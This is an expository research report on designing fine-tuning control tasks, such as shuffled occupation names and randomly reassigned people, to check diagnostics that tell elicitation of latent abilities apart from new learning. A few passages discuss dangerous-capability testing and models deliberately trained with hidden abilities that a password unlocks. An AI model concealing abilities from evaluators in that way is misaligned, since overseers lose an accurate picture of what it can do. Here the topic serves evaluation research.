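# Tasks that contradict a model's prior as positive controls for telling elicitation from new learning

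## What do elicitation diagnostics claim to show, and why do they need tasks with a known answer?

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents, and most of what it can later do comes from that stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually inputs paired with the answers the trainer wants, which are called labels. Each example shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the label more probable. Even before fine-tuning, the model gives some answers to almost any question a higher probability than others. These initial probabilities are its prior.

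Fine-tuning often raises a model's score a great deal, but the score alone doesn't show where the gain came from. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 70 per cent after training on a thousand solved ones. The examples may have taught the model chemistry, or the model may have already learned the chemistry in pretraining and the examples only got it to use it. Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out an ability the model already has. New learning, which some papers call teaching and others capability creation, is training that adds task information the model did not have. An elicitation diagnostic is a measurement on a fine-tuning run that is meant to tell which of these happened.

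Whether training elicits an ability or creates it matters most directly to people who test models for dangerous abilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, point out that latent abilities have been discovered in many models, sometimes long after release, so a test that finds nothing may have used the wrong prompt. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability, whereas teaching a model a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. The question also matters in experiments where a weak model supervises a strong one, because a strong model that already has the ability needs only a little guidance from the weak one.

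### Three measurements on a training run

The oldest approach is to look at how much training data the gain required. A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples. If the model already had the ability, a handful of examples should produce most of the gain, because they only have to indicate which of the model's abilities the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2"; one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the trainer wants. New learning should require more examples, because each supplies only part of what is missing. Donoway and colleagues condense the curve into a single number, the excess description length (EDL), which estimates how many bits of generalisable information the model took from its training data.

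Parameter efficiency measures how many of the model's parameters had to change. Much fine-tuning today uses LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small low-rank matrices added to its weights, typically less than one per cent of the parameter count. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports results from training far fewer. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The reasoning is that so few parameters cannot store much new knowledge, of chemistry for example, so the model must already have had it. The paper calls this only "a potential route" to telling elicitation from new learning. That caution is right, because a low parameter count on tasks that look like elicitation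 means little until someone has shown that the count is high on tasks that require new learning.

Weight distance is the simplest of the three diagnostics to compute. It treats the model's weights before and after fine-tuning as two points in a space with billions of dimensions and measures the distance between them. A short distance would suggest elicitation and a long one new learning. But a small change in the weights can alter the output a great deal, and a large one can barely alter it, so this diagnostic needs checking against cases with a known answer more than the others do.

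### Two definitions, and where they disagree

All three measurements assume some definition of what it means for an ability to be "already there". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the two current definitions, which is based on information. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score on the task when the program can use the model's weights. If a task has high complexity without the model and low complexity with it, the model contains most of the information the task requires. Applied to fine-tuning, the same idea measures a task's novelty as the minimum number of bits of information that training data must supply for the model to answer correctly.

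Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build actual programs from compressed training data, adapter weights or prompts. The length of each program that works is an upper limit on the complexity. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some of the tasks they tried, which were mathematics, translation and instruction following. A short program proves that the model needed little, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model needed a lot, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has thought of. They also decline to name a length at which adaptation stops being superficial, because they see no principled way to choose it.

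Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from behaviour instead. They ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and optimisation, and call that set of behaviours its accessible support. The budget is needed because a language model gives some probability to practically every string of text, so almost any correct answer is possible in principle. Behaviours in a *basin* turn up under ordinary sampling. Those in a *tail* are rare on a single try but appear if one draws enough samples. Others lie behind a *barrier* and take a long run of individually improbable steps to reach, as in a hard proof or a task with many tool calls. The remaining behaviours are ones the model does not support at all. Li and Liu call training elicitation if it only shifts probability within the accessible support,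 and creation if it changes the support.

Their account explains why a sudden jump in score is poor evidence of new learning. Much reinforcement learning on language models maximises a reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the pretrained model's output distribution. At the optimum, a rare answer becomes more likely than a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio between their original probabilities. If a correct answer starts out a thousand times less probable than the usual mistake, that logarithm is about 6.9, so with β at 0.1 a reward advantage of 0.7 is enough. The score then jumps even though training only amplified an answer the pretrained model could already produce, though rarely.

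The two definitions agree on easy cases but differ on some that are important for building controls. Suppose 1,000 invented names are each permanently assigned "red" or "blue" by a coin toss. In this arbitrary-assignment task, a model can learn the answers but cannot infer them. The pretrained model will give the right colour for any one name about half the time, so each correct answer on its own is well within a basin. But getting all 1,000 right requires 1,000 bits of information that the model cannot have had, and getting even 90 per cent right requires about 530. This is new learning under the information definition. Under the accessible-support definition, the result depends on whether a behaviour is a single reply or the full set of 1,000, which Li and Liu do not specify. They present accessible support as a diagnostic concept, relative to a model, a decoding method, an evaluation signal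 and a budget.

Search produces the opposite disagreement. A few lines of code can make a model try partial proofs, check them and extend the promising ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count program length and ignore running time, so by their measure almost nothing was added to the model. Li and Liu would class the same gain as crossing a barrier, because the search changed what the model can reach.

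The information definition is better for checking diagnostics because it can supply a known answer. When an experimenter draws the labels at random, anyone can count the bits. Accessible support is still useful as a precaution, since one ought to sample from a model many times before declaring that it lacks an ability.

A real training run may also contain both processes. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on the same new facts differed in how well they retrieved them, depending on which forms of request they had practised earlier. Those experiments used controlled factual training, and learning from natural text may work differently. Even so, the results make it risky to treat a wrong answer as proof that the model never learned the fact. A model could learn every assignment in a control task and still fail when the test question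 is worded differently.

### Why real tasks cannot check a diagnostic

In the chemistry example, if the learning curve flattens after fifty questions, the diagnostic classifies the result as elicitation. Checking that classification requires separate evidence of whether the model had the ability beforehand. Its earlier behaviour can't settle this because, as Donoway and colleagues observe, a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical scores. Searching the pretraining data helps only a little, since the model may not have retained a chemistry textbook it was trained on, and may be able to work the answers out without one.

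Agreement between diagnostics is weaker evidence of elicitation than it looks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that needing few examples and needing few trained parameters are both symptoms of a short program. If so, a learning curve and a parameter count that both point to elicitation are hardly independent evidence, because a mistaken assumption about how information relates to training would make both misleading.

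Laboratories routinely handle this difficulty with controls. A technician who tests blood for a virus also tests a sample to which she has added the virus (the positive control) and one she knows to be clean (the negative control). If the positive control comes back negative, she throws out the whole batch, however plausible the patients' results look.

This report treats elicitation diagnostics as tests for new learning. A positive control is therefore a task known to require new learning, and a sound diagnostic must report new learning on it. A negative control is a task that relies on an ability the model is known to have already, and a sound diagnostic must report elicitation on it. Someone looking for hidden abilities might swap these labels. Both kinds of control are necessary, because a diagnostic that always returned "elicitation" would pass every negative control.

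Negative controls are easier to make than positive controls, because an experimenter can put an ability into a model and then hide it. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models with hidden abilities that a password reveals. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, reduced the information it needed to learn the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Positive controls require evidence that the model lacks the ability. Prior-contradicting tasks, whose correct answers differ systematically from those the pretrained model favours, appear to provide it. If a model confidently expects the wrong answer, it seems that the right one has to come from the training data.

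### Where the idea of random answers comes from

Machine learning researchers have used made-up answers before to find out what a learning system can do unaided. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in standard image collections with a random one, then trained ordinary networks on them without changing the training settings. On CIFAR10, which has small pictures in ten categories, an Inception network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pictures and 9.78 per cent on new ones, which is chance level. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger version fitted 95.2 per cent of the random training labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

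This is a random-label control, a task with nothing learnable in it, because the training labels carry no information about the test labels. For diagnostics, it shows that a network can change its weights enough to fit its training data perfectly and still acquire nothing that helps on a new example. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels do learn the statistical structure of the images, which sometimes helped when the networks were later trained on fresh data. So "nothing learnable" describes only the relation between input and label, and the weights may still end up with useful content.

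A random-label control cannot serve as a positive control, since there is no new ability for the model to gain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) comes much closer to providing one. It studies probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states to test whether a property, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from them. A probe that scores well may have found the property in the model, or it may have learned the task from its training examples. This is nearly the same problem as telling elicitation from new learning, except that the learning would happen in the probe rather than in the model.

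To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and in similar proportions. A probe can therefore succeed on new sentences made up of words that appeared in its training data, but only by memorising each word's tag. Some reviews, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), say only that control tasks give inputs random labels, which leaves out the consistency that makes the task learnable. If the labels were drawn separately for each example, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, there would be nothing to learn that applied to new examples.

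Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task *selectivity*. Probing an older language model, ELMo, they found these figures for part-of-speech tagging:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

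The three probes are indistinguishable on the real task, so that column alone gives no reason to trust one less than another. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on real tags but lowered it by twelve points on random ones. Cutting the number of training sentences also improved selectivity for this task, which suggested to Hewitt and Liang that the real tags took fewer examples to learn. These results illustrate the ideas behind parameter efficiency and learning curves, and the random tags serve as a control to show that they work. Some other restrictions, including dropout, which was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

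The analogy is limited because success on random tags counts against a probe, whereas a fine-tuned model has to succeed on a positive control, or there is no new learning for the diagnostic to detect. The method itself is also open to objection. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48 per cent on randomly assigned tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that, because the answers are random, the probe alone must have learned them. The same problem applies to fine-tuning. Although random answers cannot already be in the model, the mechanisms for storing and recalling them may well be, and a model with good mechanisms could learn the answers from so little training that it looks like elicitation.

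Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later kept the control tasks but replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. They argued that this removes the need to tune the probe by hand. Donoway and colleagues name that work as a forerunner of EDL. Researchers have also begun to design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an internal state from a given point in a model's chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one of the controls gives each position its own fixed random label.

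### How far the direct evidence goes

The closest work on elicitation itself is *Bits That Count*, which uses EDL to study both learning curves and the capacity of trainable parameters, across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than new learning to reach comparable performance, and its controlled experiments link this difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. No study appears to have compared learning curves, parameter efficiency and weight distance on one matched set of prior-contradicting tasks, though one may exist, since the literature is young and scattered. For now, comparing the three diagnostics means comparing results from different models, tasks and training recipes.

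## Does contradicting a model's expectations force it to learn something new?

Contradicting a model's expectations does not by itself force it to learn something new. Suppose a model that can tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones is fine-tuned on reviews with the two labels swapped, so that a rave counts as "negative". Before this training, the model gets nearly every answer wrong, and confidently. But it can already do the hard part of the task, such as recognising sarcasm or faint praise, so it only has to learn that the labels are swapped. That takes one bit of information if the usual rule and the reversed one are the only candidates and are equally likely.

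A very low score is a sign of knowledge. A model that knew nothing about sentiment would guess and get about half of the swapped labels right. To get only 5 per cent right, a model has to tell good reviews from bad ones very reliably. A confidently wrong model still needs something from its training data, but it may need very little.

### How one example can settle the rule

Donoway and colleagues describe this situation with a toy model they call hypothesis collapse. A learner considers m possible rules equally likely, so it has log₂ m bits of uncertainty. When it sees a labelled example that only one of the rules could have produced, its uncertainty falls to zero. Their "2 + 2" example is based on this reasoning.

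The formal result requires that exactly one rule fit the example and that the rules divide evenly among the possible labels, so that with m rules and k labels, m/k rules predict each label. Both conditions can hold only when there are exactly as many rules as labels. Swapped sentiment meets them, with two rules and two labels. Shuffling the names of eight occupations, so that "nurse" might now mean lawyer, does not, because there are 8! = 40,320 possible shuffles and only eight labels. Seeing the new name for one occupation removes three bits of uncertainty and leaves 5,040 shuffles. A learner needs seven well-chosen examples to identify the shuffle, and gets the eighth name by elimination.

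Donoway and colleagues also write that a label's mutual information with the rule can exceed the label's entropy, which is at most one bit for a binary label. This is impossible, because mutual information is an average that never exceeds the entropy of either variable, but a single surprising label can carry more than one bit. If a learner gives the reversed rule one chance in a thousand, the first reversed label carries about ten bits. This matters here because a pretrained model is rarely neutral between "positive means positive" and its opposite.

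The toy learner also updates its beliefs perfectly, which gradient descent does not. Fine-tuning may teach the model the reversed rule at once, or it may correct some answers at a time before the model applies the rule generally. Donoway and colleagues present their toy models as conceptual illustrations. This one shows that a single example can be enough in principle, but it gives little indication of how many a real model will need.

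### Novelty in bits

The shortest-program definition gives a measure that doesn't depend on how a particular model learns. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write it as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P_θ a program P that can use those weights. Novelty in bits is this length.

The definition does not include how strongly the model expected something else. Adding a line that swaps the two outputs of any program that uses the model to classify sentiment produces a program that gets the same score on the swapped task. The same line turns a program for the swapped task into one for the ordinary task, so the novelty of the two tasks can differ by at most the length of that line, however confident the model was beforehand.

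Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that would raise the scores of three models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from English to French (FLORES-200) and instruction following (IFEval). The pretrained models initially scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on the mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs barely improved on that. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The best scores on instruction following required slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

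Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million for instruction following. After post-training, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. Part of that drop may be because the post-training data for these models included the training sets of both tasks. They acknowledge this and ran two more tasks to separate the effects. In any case, a task's novelty depends on the checkpoint, so a control that is new to one version of a model may be familiar to the next.

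These lengths are upper limits, and some are very loose. The best SmolLM3 score on mathematics took a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly a complete copy of the model's weights at 16 bits each. But the largest training set in the study was only about 30 million bits. Anyone with the original model, the data and the training code could in principle rerun the training and reproduce the weights, so the true minimum must be far lower.

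The method of building a program can also make a contradicting task seem more novel than it is. One method stores training examples inside the program and uses the model's predictions to compress them. The less probable a label is under the model, the more bits it takes. This method would therefore produce a long program for swapped sentiment labels, although one line of code would be enough to swap them.

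Random answers remove the uncertainty because they set a minimum program length. Suppose an experimenter gives each of 500 people one of eight occupations at random. Each person's occupation takes three bits, so there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰ possible assignments. With the weights fixed, a program can produce only one of them, and there are fewer than 2¹⁴⁸⁰ programs shorter than 1,480 bits. The chance that any of these programs reproduces the assignment is therefore below 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This holds for every model whose pretraining ended before the draw. If the program needs to get only 90 per cent of the occupations right, the minimum falls to about 1,125 bits.

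The random assignment needs at least about 1,500 bits of new information, while the program that took Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent on mathematics was almost three times as long. This doesn't show that the mathematics was more novel, because the figure for the assignment is a lower bound and the figure for the mathematics is an upper bound. The two figures can't supply an absolute cut-off either. A rule that counted only tasks above 4,000 bits as new learning would misclassify the random assignment, and a cut-off of 1,000 bits would classify the mathematics as new learning because of a program that may be much longer than necessary.

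### Four versions of one task

Contradiction and novelty are thus separate properties, and an experimenter can vary them separately. Suppose she picks 500 real people, spread over eight occupations, whose occupations the model reliably knows. Each example is a sentence that mentions one of them without hinting at what they do, such as "Marie Curie was late for the train", and the model has to reply with an occupation. Changing the answers, and in one case the people, gives four tasks:

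| | About 15 bits | About 1,500 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the prior | Shuffled names: real people, with the eight occupation names exchanged among themselves | Reassigned people: real people, each with a random occupation |
| No prior | Nonsense names: real people, with eight nonsense words for the occupations | Invented people: made-up people, each with a random occupation |

If the occupation names are shuffled, every scientist might become a "chef" and every chef a "lawyer". The model already knows which people share an occupation, so it only has to learn which name now stands for which occupation. That takes log₂ 40,320 = 15.3 bits. Using nonsense names also takes 15.3 bits, since there are just as many ways to pair eight words with eight occupations. If people are instead reassigned individually, Marie Curie might become a lawyer and Charles Darwin a singer, so knowing that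 both were scientists doesn't help. Learning the new assignments takes 500 × 3 = 1,500 bits, and so does learning the occupations of invented people. These two 1,500-bit tasks are positive controls, and the two 15-bit tasks can serve as negative controls. The negative controls are demanding because the model's score before training gives no sign that it has the ability.

The most useful comparison for checking a diagnostic is between shuffled names and reassigned people. Both tasks use the same people, sentences and eight answer words, and the model's old answers are nearly all wrong in both. The tasks differ only in the number of bits. A sound diagnostic should classify the shuffled names as elicitation and the reassigned people as new learning.

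Comparing shuffled names with nonsense names varies the contradiction while keeping the novelty at 15.3 bits. If the diagnostic's reading changes, it is responding to the prior. Comparing reassigned people with invented people does the same at 1,500 bits, but less cleanly, because the people also differ. A model has many associations with Marie Curie and few with a made-up name, which might make a new fact about her either easier or harder to learn. Comparing nonsense names with invented people varies the novelty without any contradiction, but has the same weakness.

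The task with shuffled names causes far more initial surprise than the task with invented people, although it needs only about a hundredth of the information. Suppose the model gives each person's true occupation a probability of 99 per cent and divides the rest equally among the other seven. Each contradictory label then carries log₂ 700, or about 9.5 bits, of surprise on first sight, which comes to about 4,700 bits for 500 people. The model has no preference among occupations for the invented people, so their labels carry only 1,500 bits in total.

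Random draws don't contradict the prior every time. About one in eight of the reassigned people, or 62 or 63 out of 500, will get their true occupation by chance. If the experimenter rules this out, seven options remain for each person and the total falls from 1,500 bits to 1,404. The model's knowledge is now slightly useful because it rules out one answer. If there are only two labels, ruling out the model's prediction leaves one answer for each item, and the whole task falls to one bit. A two-label task therefore cannot both contradict the model on every item and be highly novel. For the shuffled names, requiring a contradiction every time removes very little information. Of the 40,320 shuffles, 14,833 leave no name in its old place, and specifying one of these still takes 13.9 bits.

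The 15-bit figure also assumes that the model knows all 500 occupations. If it didn't know 20 of them, learning those 20 alone could require up to 60 bits, four times as many as the shuffle. Matching the tasks therefore includes checking beforehand which occupations the model knows.

### Why the answers have to be learnable

In the two random tasks, each person keeps the same occupation throughout and appears in new sentences at test, like the words in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For example, Marie Curie is a lawyer both in a sentence where she is late for the train and in one where she buys an umbrella. Drawing a new occupation for every sentence would turn the task into a random-label control.

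The test must also use people from the training set, because a model that has learned every assignment will still score 12.5 per cent on anyone else, which is the rate for guessing among eight options.

In the shuffled and nonsense tasks, testing the model on people left out of training is a useful check on how it learned. A model may store more information than the bit count requires. It could work out the eight-name key, or it could memorise 500 separate answers as though they were random. Both would give a perfect score on people seen in training, but only the key would let the model name the occupations of unseen people. If a diagnostic indicates new learning on the shuffled names, the experimenter should first check the score on unseen people. A failure there would suggest that the diagnostic had correctly detected memorising, and that the training run had not worked as a negative control.

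### What happens when researchers flip the labels

Experiments with swapped labels began with in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples and the weights stay fixed. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this on six two-way classification tasks, including sentiment, with 16 examples of each class in the prompt. The test questions kept their original labels, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would score close to zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with ordinary examples to 22.5 per cent with fully swapped ones. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent. Since the weights never changed, models that followed the swap could evidently do the reversed task already.

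Smaller models mostly did not follow the reversed labels. Their scores stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below chance, even when every label was reversed. The GPT-3 models and the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM fell to chance but no further, though instruction tuning had made PaLM better at tasks with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". The reversed task and the foo/bar task each need about one bit of information, and 32 examples supply many times that. The small models therefore had enough information about the task but lacked the ability to act on the examples against their prior.

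Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the sharp division between large and small models. They tested the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families with every number of examples that fitted in the prompt, and recorded the predicted probabilities as well as the answers. They found that smaller models did respond to swapped labels and that large ones never fully overcame the prior. Accuracy rose well above guessing, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the curves had levelled off by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models about the swap helped only at first. The remaining disagreement is partly about measurement, because predicted probabilities can change a lot before any answer changes.

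Kossen and colleagues also replaced "negative" and "positive" with "A" and "B". Models learned these arbitrary labels more slowly than the ordinary ones but faster than the swapped ones. They learned "A means negative" and "B means negative" about equally well, which suggests that they had no prior about the letters. The same check would work for the nonsense occupation names. In another task, models had to say which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. No pretraining data could have contained those messages, yet almost every model did better than guessing after seeing labelled examples, so these models learned new information that didn't contradict their expectations.

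Newer work has the same problem with swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), whose subtitle is about why small models "cannot flip their labels", extends the design to a three-way task. The model has to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the experimenters rotate the three labels. Three labels can be arranged in six ways, so specifying the rule still takes only 2.6 bits.

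Training can change how readily a model follows examples that contradict its prior. Symbol tuning, a 2023 method, fine-tunes a model on many tasks after replacing their labels with uninformative symbols, which forces it to rely on the examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports that symbol tuning raised a 540-billion-parameter model's score on 11 language tasks from 82.2 to 84.4 per cent. This modest gain does not measure how well the model follows reversed labels. But the method trains the model to use examples in general, and gives it no information about the particular task in the next prompt.

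Elicitation diagnostics examine training runs, so evidence from fine-tuning is more relevant to them. Bornschein and colleagues used Navigate, a BIG-Bench Hard task in which the model reads a list of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. They swapped "yes" and "no" and compared three ways of adapting the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model: examples in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples. The model did poorly on the reversed task with prompting alone. It did much better with either kind of fine-tuning, and best with the combined method.

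With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than both methods that used examples in the prompt. Bornschein and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model had not yet learned the task and scored close to chance. The other two methods were solving the puzzle and then giving the reversed answer, which put them below chance. As in the sentiment example, the lower score came from the model that was better at the underlying task. A learning curve for a swapped task can start below chance and rise above it, and someone who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for a model gradually learning a skill.

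They also put an instruction before each example, saying that all answers were flipped and that the model should reply with the opposite of what it thought was right. This improved both kinds of fine-tuning considerably, as one would expect if training mostly had to teach the model that the labels were flipped, since an instruction can convey that too. A similar instruction would not help with the reassigned people unless it listed all 500 of them.

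A second task in the same study resembles the shuffled occupations. In Geometric Shapes, the model chooses among five shapes, and Bornschein and colleagues permuted the answers. Five labels can be arranged in 120 ways, so specifying one arrangement takes 6.9 bits. Every method began below random guessing because pretraining favoured the old answers. Fine-tuning can therefore overcome a contradictory prior when the task contains little new information. But the published comparisons do not include a random assignment of the same size, so we cannot tell from them how much longer it would have taken to learn one.

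### Contradictory facts against merely new ones

Research on updating what models know comes closest to the other half of the four-way design, where novelty is high in both cases and only the contradiction varies. An early study, *Facts as Experts* (2020), used a language model with an editable external memory of facts. The paper reports that the model easily used new facts that were consistent with its pretraining. When the researchers replaced the answers to a whole set of test questions with plausible alternatives, the model made nearly twice as many errors as on the original set. The paper attributes the extra errors to conflict between the edited memory and the knowledge in the model's weights.

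In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) compared how models learn contradictory and non-contradictory facts during fine-tuning. They taught 2,000 facts to GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, then added 1,000 more that either contradicted something the model had learned or did not. To make sure the non-contradictory facts were new, they had another model invent them by imitating real ones, so that a statement about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux became one about a fictitious Sylvan Myrthil. When they trained all the weights until the model had learned the added facts, the contradictory ones took twice as many passes through the data. When they used LoRA with the same fixed settings for both kinds, the models learned the contradictory facts less well.

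A contradictory fact and a new one of the same form need about the same number of bits, since each selects one answer from a similar range. The contradictory fact nonetheless takes twice the training, so training effort is an unreliable measure of novelty. A run that needed many passes may have been replacing an old answer without adding much information.

Learning contradictory facts also did more damage to unrelated knowledge. In GPT-2 small, ordinary fine-tuning on non-conflicting facts lowered accuracy on the 2,000 unrelated old facts to about 93 per cent. With contradictory facts, accuracy on the old ones fell below 60 per cent, even when there were only 10 to 100 to learn. Restricting the updates to neurons that earlier training had hardly used did not prevent this. If a model's unrelated knowledge also changes when it learns a contradiction, a measurement of the total change in the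 weights will include those changes, even though they don't improve the task score.

These results apply only partly to the occupation tasks. The models are small and old by current standards. In the main test, the contradictory facts conflicted with facts the researchers had recently taught the model, and a belief from a few passes of fine-tuning may be easier or harder to dislodge than one from pretraining. The new facts also involve unfamiliar names while the contradictory ones do not, which is the same weakness as in comparing reassigned with invented people.

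In another experiment, Clemente and colleagues tested a pretrained GPT-2 directly. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and on its gradients (the weight changes that a fact would call for) to predict whether the fact was familiar, new or contradictory. The best classifier was right 94.7 per cent of the time, before the model had trained on the fact. Some of that accuracy may come from the invented names. But if contradiction affects the gradients so distinctly, a diagnostic based on the resulting weight changes could be detecting the contradiction and missing the novelty. Controls in which every new answer is also contradictory would not reveal this mistake.

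## How can a control be matched to the real task in difficulty and format?

A control is a fair test of a diagnostic only if it resembles the real task in everything except the source of the gain. Suppose a researcher wants to use weight distance to tell whether training on chemistry questions with one-letter answers taught a model anything new. As a positive control, she trains the model to write a short biography of each of 500 invented people, and the weights move a long way. This doesn't show that weight distance detects new learning, because the model had to produce fifty words per example instead of one letter, and every word contributed to the weight changes. Training it to write familiar facts in an unfamiliar style might have moved the weights just as far.

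Label balance can distort a diagnostic that counts bits. If 90 per cent of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that has learned only that proportion has an average loss of 0.47 bits per label. If the answers are evenly split, the average loss is 1 bit. Over 1,000 examples the totals are 469 and 1,000 bits, even though the model's predictions don't depend on the questions in either case.

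Wrong labels matter most when the task contains little information. Suppose the shuffled occupation names task has 500 training sentences, and 5 per cent of their labels are wrong at random. Specifying which labels are wrong and what replaced them takes about 213 bits, while specifying the shuffle takes 15. A model trained until it fits every label will have stored about fourteen times as much information about the errors as about the task. EDL corrects for this in principle, because it subtracts the bits the final model would need for equally noisy new examples, but weight distance has no such correction.

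### What to match, and how to measure it

Inputs are the easiest thing to match, because the control and the real task can often use the same ones. Where they can't, the experimenter can keep the same sentence patterns and match the length in tokens, the chunks of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes.

Answers should have the same number of tokens in both tasks, and the model should assign them about the same probability as text before training. An invented word such as "blicket" may start with a probability of one in ten million, which gives a loss of about 23 bits the first time it appears. Most of that loss is there because the model hasn't yet learned that the word is a permitted answer. Listing the permitted answers in every prompt removes much of it. The number of options and the frequency of each can be matched by counting.

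Comparing starting points requires both accuracy and loss, the average number of bits of surprise per label, because accuracy alone can make different starting points look the same. If the reassigned people get their occupations entirely at random, the model starts with about 12.5 per cent accuracy on both them and the invented people. But if it puts 99 per cent of its probability on each reassigned person's true occupation, its loss is about 8.3 bits per label for the reassigned people and 3 bits for the invented ones.

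The ceiling is the best score the model can reach with all the data and a well-chosen learning rate. Finding it takes several long training runs. If the real task levels off at 80 per cent because experts disagree about the answers, a control that reaches 100 per cent has a different learning curve for reasons unrelated to novelty.

Difficulty is harder to measure. Counting bits isn't enough, because a short rule can still be slow to learn by gradient descent, such as deciding whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of ones. A practical measure is how many examples a learner without the prior needs. The experimenter trains a small, randomly initialized network on 500 examples of each task, then on 1,000, 2,000 and so on, and notes when it first reaches a fixed score. If the control takes four times as many examples as the real task, a pretrained model may also learn the control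 more slowly for reasons unrelated to what it already knew.

This works well for the occupation tasks. A network with random weights has no information about Marie Curie or anyone else, so the true, shuffled and reassigned occupations are all arbitrary lists of names and labels to it. It should need about the same number of examples to learn each list. If it needs fewer for the shuffled list, the names probably contain clues, perhaps because many of the composers have German first names. A score above chance on people left out of training would confirm this.

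Using a randomly initialised network to compare the difficulty of a task and its control fails on most real tasks. A network trained this way on 1,000 chemistry questions would score at chance, as it would on any control of similar difficulty, so the scores wouldn't show whether the two were equally hard. The best substitute is a small pretrained model that can read the questions but knows little chemistry, though its scores would also reflect its own prior, making them a less clean measure of difficulty.

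### What cannot be matched at once

Some of these requirements conflict. A model whose prior contradicts the task and a model with no prior can't be given the same starting accuracy and loss without removing the contradiction, which is what the experimenter wanted to vary. Comparisons that vary only the novelty avoid this problem, and which one to use depends on the model's starting accuracy on the real task. Comparing shuffled names with reassigned people is the better guide if the model starts well below chance, while comparing nonsense names with invented people is better if it starts at chance.

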